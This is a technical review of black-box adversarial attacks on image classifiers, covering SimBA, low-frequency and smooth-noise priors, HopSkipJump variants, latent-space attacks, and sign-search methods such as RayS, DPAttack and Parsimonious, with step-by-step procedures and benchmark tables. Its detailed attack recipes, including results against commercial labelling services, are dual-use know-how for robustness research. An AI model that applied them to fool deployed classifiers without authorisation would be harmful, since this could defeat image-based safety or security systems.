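Attacks that estimate a gradient make many queries before they change the image at all. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, which skips the estimate and keeps every small change that helps. SimBA needs the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label and a set Q of mutually perpendicular directions of length 1.

1. Pick a direction q at random from Q and remove it from the set.
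2. Query the current picture plus εq, where ε is a fixed step size. If the probability of the correct label has fallen, keep the change.
3. Otherwise, query the current picture minus εq, and keep that change if the probability has fallen.
4. If neither sign helps, leave the picture as it was.
5. Return to step 1 until the label changes or the budget runs out.

In a targeted attack, the attacker instead keeps changes that raise the probability of the target label. A direction takes one query if the first sign works and two if it doesn't. Guo, Gardner and colleagues measured an average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update.

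Because the directions are at right angles and the attack never reuses one, the kept changes can't cancel each other. After T kept changes, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of exactly ε√T. With the published step size of 0.2, a hundred kept changes give a length of 2. Halving ε allows four times as many changes within the same length, so the attacker can use more queries to get a smaller perturbation.

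The plain version of SimBA changes one colour value of one pixel at a time. SimBA-DCT instead changes the picture by one cosine wave at a time, starting with the lowest eighth of the frequencies. If it runs out of these waves, it adds another thirty-second of the frequencies and continues.

The same ε changes individual pixel values much less when it is spread over a wave. A step of 0.2 on a single pixel value moves it by a fifth of its range, or 51 of the 255 levels in an ordinary image file. Spread over a wave that covers a 224 × 224 picture, the same step changes no value by more than about 0.0018, or less than half a level. If the attacker had to send the picture as an ordinary image file, rounding would erase the first wave completely. SimBA-DCT in this form therefore needs unrounded values or larger steps.

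Guo, Gardner and colleagues tested single steps along low-frequency waves and along individual pixel values on ResNet-50. Adding or subtracting the step lowered the probability of the correct label for 98% of the waves, compared with 73% of the pixel values. The probability also fell faster along the waves. If the loss were linear, one of the two signs would work for every direction with a nonzero slope. But the slope along one pixel value is so small that curvature can outweigh it, and the attack then wastes both queries.

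They then ran both versions on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that ResNet-50 had first classified correctly. The means below count queries until success.

| | Untargeted, pixels | Untargeted, DCT | Targeted, pixels | Targeted, DCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median queries | 944 | 582 | 7,038 | 4,854 |
| Mean queries | 1,665 | 1,283 | 7,899 | 8,824 |
| Mean ℓ2 length | 3.98 | 3.06 | 9.53 | 7.04 |
| Success rate | 98.6% | 97.8% | 100% | 96.5% |

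Searching among low-frequency cosine waves instead of single pixels lowers the median query count by 38% in untargeted attacks and 31% in targeted ones. The mean falls by less in untargeted attacks and rises by 12% in targeted ones, because SimBA-DCT, the low-frequency method, needs very many queries on a minority of images. It also fails more often, so an attacker who must succeed on every image may prefer single pixels.

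If the lowest eighth of frequencies means 28 × 28 waves per colour, as in the earlier experiments, SimBA-DCT tries all 2,352 of these waves within about 3,400 queries. The median targeted attack took 4,854 queries, so it had already moved on to higher frequencies by the time it succeeded. The attack also uses each low-frequency wave only once and at a fixed strength, even if a larger change would help.

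The untargeted saving of a factor of 1.6 is modest for a 64-fold reduction in dimension. The progress from each SimBA step is roughly proportional to the slope along one direction, and slopes in the subspace are larger by a factor of √(64s), where s is the share of the gradient's squared norm that the subspace captures. A share of a quarter would make the attack about 4 times as fast, while the measured factor corresponds to only about 4%. However, steps of 0.2 on a single pixel value are too large for the linear approximation to hold well, so this estimate is weak evidence about the gradient itself.

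The search procedure mattered more than the prior in these tests. SimBA with single pixels, which assumes nothing about neighbouring values, averaged 1,665 queries and succeeded on 98.6% of the images. The bandit attack with tiles, run with its default settings, averaged 5,251 queries and succeeded on 80.5%.

### Low frequency or only fewer dimensions?

All of these attacks both reduce the dimension and keep the low-frequency waves, so comparing them with a search of the full space can't separate the two effects. According to the gain formula, a random subspace saves no queries, so only the choice of low-frequency waves should matter. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports a hard-label test consistent with this, in which attacks using low-frequency Fourier waves succeeded significantly more often than attacks using random vectors from a subspace of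 almost the same size.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, compared frequency bands with equal numbers of waves. They used 299 × 299 pixel images and kept n × n DCT coefficients per colour, with n = 256, 128, 64 or 32. For n = 128, which keeps 18.3% of the coefficients, the four bands were as follows.

- The low band keeps the 128 × 128 lowest frequencies.
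- The high band removes the lowest 270 × 270 frequencies and keeps the remaining L-shaped strip.
- The middle band keeps a similar strip between about 191 and 230, with equal numbers of waves removed below and above it.
- The random band picks about 29 frequencies at random and keeps every wave that has one of them in either direction. Results for this band are averages over three draws.

A wave belongs to the high band if its frequency is high in at least one direction, so the band also includes waves that alternate quickly from left to right but slowly from top to bottom.

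Sharma and colleagues used the momentum iterative method, which follows the signs of the gradient like projected gradient descent but uses a running average of past gradients. To confine the perturbation to a frequency band, they took its DCT, set all coefficients outside the band to zero and transformed the result back. They computed each gradient through this filter, so the attack searched for the best perturbation within the band. Every test used 1,000 images, with an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255 for untargeted attacks and 32/255 for targeted ones.

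The targets included a normally trained NASNet and an Inception-ResNet that its developers had hardened by adversarial training, or training on attacked pictures. Sharma and colleagues also put the preprocessing steps of the four best defences from a 2017 NeurIPS competition in front of the hardened network. One used a trained noise remover, another resized and padded the picture at random, a third shifted and rotated it, and the fourth applied median smoothing.

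The low band beat the high, middle and random bands in every comparison, on both defended and undefended networks. Smoothing the perturbation with a Gaussian filter, or shrinking it and enlarging it again with bilinear interpolation, gave the same pattern of results as the low band. The benefit therefore comes from the low frequencies rather than the DCT in particular.

Low-frequency attacks outperformed unrestricted ones only when the target had a defence. On the hardened network, they did better with a single untargeted step and with ten targeted steps. With ten untargeted steps, the unrestricted attack already succeeded almost every time, so restricting it to low frequencies could only hinder it. With the preprocessing steps in place, low-frequency perturbations did much better than unrestricted ones, and the competition's winning defence protected against them no better than the hardened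 network alone.

The unrestricted attack did better than the low-frequency attack on NASNet but was much weaker on the hardened network, where the low-frequency attack worked about as well as it had on NASNet. Sharma and colleagues infer that adversarial training had removed weaknesses mainly at higher frequencies and left those at low frequencies almost untouched. They leave open whether low-frequency weaknesses are inherently harder to remove or whether the training produced too few smooth perturbations.

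They also attacked the targets without queries, using perturbations computed on other networks. Low-frequency perturbations transferred better to defended networks in untargeted attacks, but they did not improve targeted transfer or transfer between normally trained networks.

### Why the result on undefended networks doesn't rule out a query saving

Slow waves may still be useful against normally trained classifiers, despite the NASNet result. Sharma and colleagues note that their setting differs from that of the low-frequency boundary attack, in which the attacker may query the target. Their attacker has an exact gradient, either of the target or of a substitute network, and gets all of its entries at once. Discarding waves therefore does not make the gradient easier to obtain, and it removes whatever part of the gradient lies outside the band. To first order, the unrestricted attack can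 never do worse than the restricted one on the network whose gradient it uses.

An attacker who needs a query to measure each slope can use fewer queries by searching among low-frequency cosine waves, even if the best perturbation among them is weaker than the best overall.

The comparison between bands of equal size applies more directly to query attacks. When the number of dimensions is the same, the gain is proportional to the share of the gradient that a band captures, so the band with the largest share saves the most queries. The low band did better than the random band even on NASNet, which suggests that its share is above average on an undefended network too. However, success rates under an ℓ∞ bound measure that share only indirectly, and the experiment doesn't give the number of queries saved. The direct evidence for normally trained networks comes from the query attacks on ResNet-50.

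### Small pictures

On CIFAR-10, whose pictures have only 32 × 32 pixels, restricting the attack to low frequencies did not help, even against an adversarially trained network. Sharma and colleagues ran a ten-step untargeted attack on such a network with a bound of 8/255. It succeeded on 54.6% of the pictures with all frequencies available, 46.4% with 16 × 16 frequencies per colour, 37.0% with 8 × 8 and 26.5% with 4 × 4. Perturbations computed on a different adversarially trained network also became less effective with fewer frequencies. Those computed on a normally trained network had almost no effect with any number of frequencies, succeeding on about 14% of the pictures, compared with the target's error rate of 12.9% on unaltered pictures.

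Sharma and colleagues explain that pictures as small as those in CIFAR-10 lack the wide range of frequencies found in larger photographs. A full CIFAR-10 picture has as many frequencies as their smallest low-frequency band on ImageNet.

Here too, the attacker had exact gradients. The 4 × 4 band contains 1.6% of the dimensions, yet it keeps about a third of the attack's effect beyond the ordinary error rate. That would be useful to an attacker trying to limit queries, at least early in an attack. SimBA's query counts are more direct evidence. In targeted attacks on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, low-frequency cosine waves saved no queries, with a median of 312 compared with 297 for single pixels. Both versions always succeeded.

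### Visible waves

A smooth perturbation can be easier to see than a rough one of the same size. Sharma and colleagues found that perturbations with a bound of 16/255 were hard to notice when their frequencies were unrestricted, but were visible as blotches when limited to low frequencies with n = 128 or less. Many researchers had assumed that any perturbation within this bound is invisible. People could still tell what the photographs showed despite the blotches.

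Guo and colleagues ran into the same problem with mean squared error. In one of their examples, the low-frequency perturbation had the lower error but was more visible than independent noise. The eye tends to average out changes that alternate from pixel to pixel, but not a change that extends over a whole patch of sky. Attacks with equal bounds can therefore differ in visibility. An attacker who wants a smooth perturbation to be as inconspicuous as a rough one has to make it smaller, and so loses some of the query savings from using low-frequency waves.

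## Smooth noise when only the predicted class is returned

A hard-label attacker learns from each query only whether the classifier returned a label that suits the attack. Small changes to the image alter this answer only near the decision boundary, where the regions of two labels meet. The boundary attack moves along this boundary in random steps. Many later attacks instead stop at one point on the boundary, make a batch of queries and use the answers to estimate which direction leads deeper into the wrong-label region.

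### A gradient from yes-or-no answers

Liu and colleagues' attack uses the basic procedure of HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020. Let φ be +1 if the classifier returns a label the attacker wants and −1 otherwise.

1. At a picture x on the boundary, draw B random noise pictures u of length 1, query x + δu for each, and average the noise with the answers as signs:

   ĝ = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu) · u

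2. Move x along ĝ, as far as the wrong label allows.
3. Search by repeated halving along the line towards the original picture until x is back on the boundary, now closer to the original. Return to step 1.

Noise that gives x a wrong label is added to the average unchanged, and all other noise is added with its sign flipped. If the boundary is flat near x, every term points to the wrong-label side, and the average points roughly along the gradient. Liu and colleagues use B = 100.

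In theory, the attacker loses little by seeing only signs. Li and colleagues' theorem implies that the attacker needs about 1.6 times as many queries to reach the same cosine, and that the gain from a smooth subspace stays the same. But the theorem assumes that the picture is exactly on the boundary and that the test steps are very short. When either condition fails, the attacker loses more with rough noise than with smooth noise.

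On ResNet-50, independent noise of length δ typically moves the picture only δ/388 towards or away from the boundary. If step 3 leaves the picture farther from the boundary than that, nearly all 100 samples get the same answer and the estimate is almost useless. Noise made of 8 × 8 tiles that capture a quarter of the gradient's squared length moves the picture four times as far, so step 3 can leave the picture four times as far from the boundary before this happens.

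Curvature causes a similar problem, which mirrored queries at x + δu and x − δu remove in a score-based attack but not here. If the boundary bends by more than the noise moves the image across it, both queries return the same answer and their terms cancel (u − u = 0), so the attacker learns nothing about the gradient from either query.

The boundary looks flatter when test steps are shorter, and Liu and colleagues set the step length δ to the distance from the original image divided by the number of input values. At an ℓ2 distance of 30, such a step changes a typical pixel value by about 0.0000005, and rounding the values to save an ordinary image file would erase that change. An attacker therefore needs much longer steps against services that accept only such files, and smooth noise is more useful when steps are longer.

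### Perlin noise and QEBA

*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2019) keeps the random sidesteps of the boundary attack but biases them towards smooth patterns with Perlin noise, which computer-graphics artists use to draw clouds and terrain.

1. Lay a coarse grid over the picture and give every grid point a random direction.
2. For each pixel, take the four surrounding grid points. Multiply the pixel's offset from each of them by that point's direction (an inner product).
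3. Blend the four results with weights that change smoothly between grid points.

Perlin noise is zero at every grid point and rises and falls in between, so its blobs are all about the size of a grid cell. Low-frequency cosine noise includes waves that brighten or darken half the picture. Perlin noise contains little of these slowest waves, but this may not make the attack less effective if networks respond weakly to them.

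Smooth noise was one of several biases in this attack. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* notes that the attack also masks regions of the image and uses gradients from a surrogate model, which has to be trained. The query counts of the full attack therefore don't measure the benefit of Perlin noise on its own.

Li and colleagues' QEBA applies the idea to HopSkipJump and changes only how the attacker draws the noise. The attacker draws m random numbers and turns them into a full-size noise picture in one of three ways. The simplest is to arrange the numbers as a small picture and enlarge it by bilinear interpolation. The numbers can also serve as the lowest-frequency DCT coefficients, as in the low-frequency boundary attack, or as the weights of m principal components, which the attacker computes in advance from the gradients of other networks. These components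 take whatever shape the gradients have in common, which need not be smooth, but the attacker needs suitable networks and pictures to find them.

### Noise that changes at outlines

Enlarged or low-frequency noise is as smooth across the outline of an object as it is inside it. Liu and colleagues had found that neighbouring gradient entries agree less often where the pixels themselves differ, so they smooth the noise only among similar pixels. Their tool is a joint bilateral filter, which replaces the noise at pixel p by a weighted average of the noise at nearby pixels q. The weights depend on a second picture G, the guide:

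w(p, q) = exp(−|p − q|² / 2σₛ²) · exp(−(G(p) − G(q))² / 2σᵣ²)

The first factor favours pixels close to p, and the second favours pixels whose value in the guide is similar to p's. For 224 × 224 images, Liu and colleagues set σₛ to 8 pixels and σᵣ to 32/255, or about 0.125.

In an evenly coloured patch of sky, only the first factor matters. If the neighbourhood is wide enough, the filtered noise has a correlation of 0.996 between adjacent pixels, 0.78 at a distance of 8 pixels and 0.37 at 16. Across an outline where pixel values differ by 0.5, the second factor is about 1/2,800, so the noise on the two sides is almost independent.

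The filter also changes the strength of the noise. In the even patch, each average draws on the equivalent of about 800 pixels, which reduces the noise to about 1/28 of its original strength. A pixel unlike any of its neighbours keeps its noise at full strength. Unless the attacker corrects for this difference, the filtered noise is strongest in fine detail. This might help the attack if the largest gradient entries are there, in which case smoothing would explain only part of the improvement.

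It isn't entirely clear which picture is the guide. In the description it is the original, but in the pseudocode it is the current adversarial picture, which in a targeted attack starts as a photograph of something else. The current picture seems the better choice, because that is where the attacker is estimating the gradient.

The attack also subtracts some past gradient estimates from the new one. It does this when one of the last five estimates has a cosine similarity above 0.1 with the new one and its picture is close enough to the current one. Liu and colleagues reason that each move already goes as far as it can in its direction, so repeating the direction gains little. In their tests on MNIST, adding past gradients without this check made the attack worse. The filter and the subtraction each helped alone, and worked best together.

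The table shows targeted attacks on 50 pairs of ImageNet pictures. It gives the mean squared error between the attacked picture and the original, and the share of pictures with an error of at most 0.001 after 5,000 queries.

| Network and attack | Error, 1,000 queries | Error, 3,000 queries | Error, 5,000 queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, HopSkipJump | 0.0299 | 0.0143 | 0.0081 | 6% |
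| ResNet-50, QEBA | 0.0260 | 0.0112 | 0.0064 | 36% |
| ResNet-50, bilateral filter | 0.0190 | 0.0056 | 0.0025 | 48% |
| VGG16, HopSkipJump | 0.0308 | 0.0140 | 0.0080 | 6% |
| VGG16, QEBA | 0.0266 | 0.0135 | 0.0096 | 36% |
| VGG16, bilateral filter | 0.0214 | 0.0075 | 0.0036 | 36% |

On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump needs 5,000 queries to reach an average error of 0.0081. QEBA needs roughly 4,300 and the bilateral attack roughly 2,600, both estimated by interpolating between the table's columns. The ImageNet tests always include the subtraction of past gradients, so it is unknown how much of the bilateral attack's saving comes from the filter.

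On VGG16, QEBA succeeds six times as often as HopSkipJump after 5,000 queries, yet its average error is higher, so it must do very well on some pictures and badly on others. This would happen if its subspace contained a large part of the gradient for some pictures and almost none for the rest. With 50 pairs, though, a few bad starts could also raise the average.

Smooth noise helped far more on faces. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the errors on ResNet-50 after 3,000 queries were 0.0193 for HopSkipJump, 0.0024 for QEBA and 0.0007 for the bilateral attack. Liu and colleagues had also retrained the classifiers to recognise 100 people, so the portraits alone may not explain the larger benefit.

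### How coarse the waves should be

*GSBA^K* tests several sizes of the low-frequency subspace. The attack is score-based, but it moves along the decision boundary like HopSkipJump. In untargeted attacks, its estimate differs from HopSkipJump's mainly because it weights each noise picture by how far the wrong labels lead or trail the correct one, instead of by +1 or −1.

The test used ResNet-50 and 100 ImageNet images. Attacks had the difficult goal of making the classifier rank two chosen wrong labels above all others. An attack succeeded if the ℓ2 length of the change was at most 20. A factor of 4 corresponds to a frequency ratio of 1/4.

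| Factor per side | Dimensions | Success, 4,000 queries | Success, 8,000 queries | Median ℓ2 length, 8,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 47% | 89% | 10.30 |
| 2 | 37,632 | 59% | 94% | 8.47 |
| 3 | about 16,700 | 64% | 95% | 7.05 |
| 4 | 9,408 | 72% | 99% | 5.72 |
| 6 | about 4,200 | 66% | 97% | 6.40 |
| 8 | 2,352 | 68% | 96% | 6.92 |

Every factor above 1 helps. A factor of 4 works best, but 3 and 8 do almost as well, and the differences among the larger factors are small for a sample of 100 pictures.

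If its success rate rises evenly between 4,000 and 8,000 queries, the unrestricted attack would need about 6,400 queries to succeed on 72% of the pictures. Reducing the dimension 16-fold would then cut the number of queries by a factor of about 1.6. The median lengths are less reliable. After 4,000 queries, the unrestricted attack had a median length of 15.82, although the length was within 20 for only 47% of all pictures. The medians must therefore leave out pictures for which the attack had found no adversarial example.

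### Searching a generative model's latent space

Unlike cosine waves, which are the same for every photograph, patterns from a generative model can fit the photograph under attack. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder trained on ImageNet. Its encoder compresses the original picture x₀ into a short list of k numbers, z₀, and its decoder D turns such a list back into a picture. These lists make up the model's latent space.

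Earlier latent-space attacks changed the list and sent the decoded picture D(z) to the classifier. The decoder loses fine texture, so D(z₀) already looks different from the photograph before the attack has changed anything. Khine and colleagues send

x₀ + D(z) − D(z₀)

instead. At z = z₀ this is exactly the original photograph, and most of the decoder's errors cancel in the difference. To estimate a direction, the attacker adds random noise to z, queries the resulting pictures and averages the noise with the answers as signs, as in HopSkipJump. The attack then looks for the next boundary point along a semicircle, a method it takes from CGBA, an earlier attack on pixels.

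For small changes, each of the k numbers adds a nearly fixed pattern to the photograph. The attacker is again searching a k-dimensional subspace, and the gain still depends on how much of the gradient that subspace captures. But the decoder adapts the patterns to the photograph, so they can follow its objects and outlines.

Khine and colleagues report perturbations six times smaller than those of earlier attacks in targeted tests on ResNet-50. After 5,000 queries, the perturbed images had a structural similarity to the originals above 0.99, where 1 means identical. The autoencoder trained on ImageNet also worked on Places365 (scenes) and CelebAMask-HQ (faces).

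However, the attacker has to train or obtain the autoencoder and run the decoder for every query. The attack can only make changes that the decoder can produce, so it may miss useful ones. It also minimises the change in z, so the result may not be the smallest possible change in pixel values.

Taking differences removes most of the decoder's errors, but it doesn't give an attack on one photograph more directions to search. D(z₀) is fixed and only z can vary, so the set of differences has at most k dimensions. Khine and colleagues argue that taking differences eases the limit on dimension, because the set of all differences between two decoded pictures can have up to 2k dimensions, but that requires both pictures to vary.

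### Guessing at full strength

An attacker with fewer than 1,000 queries can run only a few rounds of gradient estimation. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* describes an attack for such query budgets that uses Bayesian optimisation instead of estimating gradients. Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding good settings when the number of trials is limited.

1. Describe a perturbation by a small grid of numbers, between 5 × 5 and 18 × 18 per colour. Under an ℓ2 bound, the numbers are the strengths of low-frequency Fourier waves. Under an ℓ∞ bound, they are the values of tiles.
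2. Query five random perturbations within the bound. Record 0 if the label changes and −1 if it doesn't.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts the result of any untried perturbation and how uncertain that prediction is, on the assumption that similar perturbations give similar results.
4. Query the perturbation with the highest expected improvement, and repeat from step 3 until the label changes or the budget runs out.

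Every failure returns the same −1, and the first success ends the attack, so the attack's model has no data on which failed perturbations came closer to succeeding. It can only steer the next guess away from earlier ones, which makes the attack in effect a series of well-spaced guesses. The attack's success depends heavily on the kind of patterns it can choose from.

Running the same attack on ResNet-50 once with low-frequency Fourier waves and once with about as many random vectors directly tests the spatial prior. Both runs used an ℓ2 bound of 20 and a limit of 1,000 queries.

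| Search space | Dimensions | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine and sine waves | 864 | 66.67% | 54.97 |
| Cosine waves only | 972 | 64.38% | 54.25 |
| Sine waves only | 972 | 63.74% | 45.72 |
| Random vectors | 972 | 33.33% | 48.25 |

With the same number of dimensions, smooth patterns nearly double the success rate. The mean query counts are similar only because they exclude failed attacks. If each failure counts as 1,000 queries, cosine and sine waves together average about 370 queries per image and random vectors about 680. The perturbation bound is loose, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 0.05, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks with small perturbations.

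A second comparison adds the waves to Sign-OPT, which searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest. Sign-OPT draws random changes to its current direction, typically 200 at a time, and checks whether each one brings the boundary nearer. Within 1,000 queries, restricting these changes to Fourier waves raised its success rate on ResNet-50 from 43.5% to 56.0% at a bound of 20, from 24.7% to 29.3% at 10, and from 13.7% to 14.0% at 5. Inception v3 and VGG16 showed the same pattern. The gain may be smallest at the tightest bound because so few slow waves can seldom be combined into an adversarial change that small.

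Whether waves or tiles worked better depended on the bound. On ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, tiles succeeded on 67.5% of the images and waves on 59.2%. Tiles can change every pixel by the full amount this bound allows. Under the ℓ2 bound of 20, waves succeeded on 66.7% and tiles on 59.5%.

### RayS and ADBA

Under an ℓ∞ bound, the attacker can simplify the search by moving every pixel value up or down by the same amount r. A perturbation is then a list of signs multiplied by r. RayS, which Chen and Gu introduced in 2020, looks for the signs that change the predicted class with the smallest r.

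1. Start with +1 everywhere, and find by repeated halving the smallest r that changes the label.
2. Cut the list of inputs into two equal blocks. Reverse the signs in one block at a time, and keep the reversal if a smaller r is now enough.
3. Cut the blocks in half and repeat, until r is within the bound or the budget runs out.

RayS starts with large blocks, which produce coarse patterns, and refines them with smaller ones. But the blocks follow the order in which the computer stores the picture. If it stores the values row by row, a block of 100 values is a strip of a single row, and RayS does not coordinate it with the rows above and below.

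ADBA (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same blocks but saves queries when comparing them. It reverses two neighbouring blocks in turn and tests each resulting pattern with one query at the current r. It reduces r step by step only if both patterns change the label, to find which one still does so at a smaller r.

### DPAttack

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, criticise both attacks for starting from a uniform pattern and splitting it at fixed positions. Their attack, DPAttack, takes its first pattern from the photograph and then reverses signs in groups that follow this pattern.

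To build the pattern, the attack cuts the photograph into small blocks, typically 4 to 16 pixels wide, and applies the DCT to each. It measures the variance of each frequency's coefficient across the blocks. It then draws random coefficients with the same variances, transforms them back and keeps only the sign of each resulting pixel value. Photographs vary mostly at low frequencies, so the pattern tends to move neighbouring pixel values in the same direction. Building it takes no queries, although the full attack uses about 15 to choose the block size.

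Liu, Zhang and colleagues justify the variances by comparing them with the sensitivity of three networks to noise at each frequency. For a vision transformer, the correlation between variance and sensitivity was 0.81 in the brightness channel and about 0.9 in the two colour channels. For ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 in the colour channels but only 0.03 in brightness. The frequency argument therefore fails for ResNet-50 in the brightness channel, to which all three networks are by far the most sensitive.

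The frequency-based patterns still work on ResNet-50, changing the label at r = 0.078 on average, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's uniform start and 0.363 for Gaussian noise. But other blocky patterns do almost as well. Random coloured squares average 0.091 and stripes of alternating sign average 0.108, though the median for stripes is 0.072, close to the frequency-based pattern's 0.069. Blockiness seems to matter more than the exact frequencies.

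A theorem further justifies the starting pattern. It assumes that a Gaussian stand-in for the gradient has a positive average correlation with the noise. γ is the resulting average agreement in sign, on a scale where 0 is chance. If the mismatch between the stand-in and the true gradient reduces this agreement by less than γ, the starting pattern matches the true gradient's signs better than chance on average.

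This assumes most of what the theorem is meant to prove. Noise can have the same strength as a gradient at each frequency without being correlated with that gradient. The attack draws its coefficients symmetrically around zero without knowing the gradient, so a pattern and its negative are equally likely, and the expected correlation is zero. Smooth noise does tend to have a stronger correlation with the gradient, positive or negative, than independent noise. An attacker can use that by testing several patterns and keeping the best, as happens when the attack chooses a block size.

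### Groups that follow the pattern

If a block covers parts of two runs, reversing it changes both at once, and the effects can cancel each other out. DPAttack avoids this by treating each run as a unit. An ImageNet image has about 150,000 values but only about 20,000, 11,000 or 6,000 runs for blocks 4, 8 or 16 pixels wide, respectively. The attack merges the runs into large groups, tests reversals of neighbouring groups much as ADBA does, and then moves on to smaller groups.

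Two theorems compare this search with fixed splits. Both assume that the true gradient's signs form coherent blocks and that the starting pattern has a weak positive correlation with them. After any number of queries, the search by runs then has on average at least as many correct signs as fixed splits. The other theorem concerns the number of queries needed to find all the signs. Let the gradient consist of K blocks, with |Bₖ| values in block k, and let γₖ be the number of runs that overlap this block. Fixed splits need at least on the order of

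Σₖ log₂(d / |Bₖ|)

queries, and the search by runs needs at most on the order of

Σₖ γₖ

For a block of one value on ImageNet, the logarithm is about 17, while γₖ is 1. Liu, Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to this case. Among the largest 2% of gradient entries, they found that coherent blocks had an average size of about 1 in convolutional networks and 2 in vision transformers. But the runs contain 7 to 25 values on average. If the gradient's signs changed at every value, a search that only reverses whole runs would never find them all. DPAttack can split runs as a fallback, but never had to on the larger pictures.

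Even independent coin tosses produce runs with an average length of 2. The measured average is near 1 probably because the largest entries are scattered and few have another large entry next to them, rather than because neighbouring signs alternate.

The attack results are stronger than the theory. The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet pictures and a bound of 0.05.

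| Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three attacks succeeded on every picture with a budget of 5,000 queries, so their average query counts are comparable. RayS needed 522 queries on average (median 263), ADBA 249 (median 102) and DPAttack 180 (median 39). DPAttack's advantage is thus largest on easy pictures, where the first pattern is almost enough. It also beat ADBA on four commercial image-labelling services at the same bound, succeeding on 75% to 100% of the pictures, compared with 33% to 83% for ADBA.

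Tests on a vision transformer with 500 queries, which varied the starting pattern and the grouping separately, show that the benefit of each depends on the other. From a uniform start, the search with fixed splits and the search with grouping by runs both succeeded on 75.5% of the pictures, because a uniform pattern has no runs to follow. DPAttack's starting pattern raised the success rate to 77.0% with fixed splits and to 85.5% with grouping by runs.

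Grouping also raised success from 52.5% to 70.5% when the attack started from Gaussian noise. Because this noise has no spatial structure, the gain can't come from preserving smooth regions. It more likely comes from DPAttack sorting the values by sign before grouping them. The attack's first few reversals can then turn all the minus signs into plus signs, which produces the uniform pattern that RayS and ADBA start from.

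## Random search with squares and other connected regions

RayS and DPAttack search for a pattern of signs using only the predicted class. An attacker who also sees class scores can tell after every query whether changing a group of signs helped, even if the predicted class stays the same. Several score-based attacks use this feedback to search for the signs without estimating a gradient.

### Why every pixel value can move by the full ε

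Let g be the input gradient and δ the perturbation. To first order, the loss rises by the sum of all products gᵢδᵢ, so the attacker has to solve a linear programme, which *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) gives in an equivalent form:

maximise Σᵢ gᵢ · δᵢ, subject to −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε for every i

Each term involves only one pixel value, so the best δᵢ has magnitude ε and the sign of gᵢ, as in a projected gradient step under this bound. The permitted perturbations form a box with 2ⁿ corners, where n is the number of pixel values, and the solution is one of these corners.

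This argument is exact only for a linear loss, and a curved loss can have its maximum inside the box. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, therefore ran projected gradient descent to convergence on CIFAR-10 images. They found that most entries of the resulting perturbations were at +ε or −ε, and results on ImageNet were similar. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method's clipped sign steps tend to push entries towards ±ε anyway.

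An attacker who considers only corners has no step size to tune and only has to choose signs. For Inception v3 there are 2^268,203 possible sign patterns. The attacker can test only a tiny fraction of them, so these attacks choose signs for whole groups of pixels.

### The Parsimonious attack

Moon and colleagues use a grid of square blocks, like the fixed tiles of the bandit attack, but make the blocks smaller as the attack proceeds. On ImageNet, they build the perturbation at 256 × 256 pixels and enlarge it to 299 × 299.

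1. Divide the perturbation into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, separately for each colour. This gives 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 blocks. Set them all to −ε.
2. For each block, query the picture with that block switched to +ε and record the change in the loss.
3. Take the block with the largest recorded gain and measure its gain again, because other switches may have changed it. Switch the block if it still has the largest gain and the gain is positive. Otherwise put it back in the list with its new value. Stop when the largest gain is no longer positive.
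4. Go through the switched blocks in the same way, and switch back any that raise the loss by returning to −ε.
5. Cut each block into four and repeat from step 2, keeping the signs found so far.

The attack handles 64 blocks at a time, so it can start changing the image before it has measured all 192. It stops as soon as the label changes.

Step 3 saves queries if switching one block never increases the gain from switching another, a property called submodularity. An old measurement is then an upper limit on the current gain, so the attacker needs to repeat only the measurements at the top of the list. Classifier losses don't generally have this property. In a two-pixel counterexample from Moon and colleagues, switching the second pixel raises the loss by 0.57 if the first is still at −ε, and by 1.43 if the first has already switched. For a linear loss, each block's gain would be 2ε times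 the sum of its gradient entries, regardless of the other blocks, so one measurement per block would be enough.

On 10,000 ImageNet pictures, with Inception v3 as the target and ε = 0.05, the Parsimonious attack succeeded on 98.5% and averaged 722 queries. The bandit attack with tiles succeeded on 94.9% and averaged 1,030. Half of the successful Parsimonious attacks took at most 237 queries, not many more than one for each of the 192 starting blocks, so very coarse patterns are often enough. With ε = 0.01, the Parsimonious attack succeeded on 81.3% and averaged 2,141 queries, while the bandit attack succeeded on 72.4% and averaged 2,318.

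The initial block size is the attack's only setting. Moon and colleagues tried 32, 64 and 128 pixels and found that the success rate stayed high, while the bandit attack's results varied more with its settings.

### SignHunter

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly published SignHunter as a preprint in 2019 and at a conference in 2020. It treats the image as a list of n values and works through the list in smaller and smaller groups.

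1. Choose a starting sign for every value, for example +1 throughout.
2. Flip all the signs, and undo the flip if the loss is lower than before.
3. Flip the first half of the list and keep or undo the flip by the same rule. Then do the same with the second half.
4. Continue with quarters, eighths and so on, down to single values. If the label still hasn't changed, start again from the perturbed picture.

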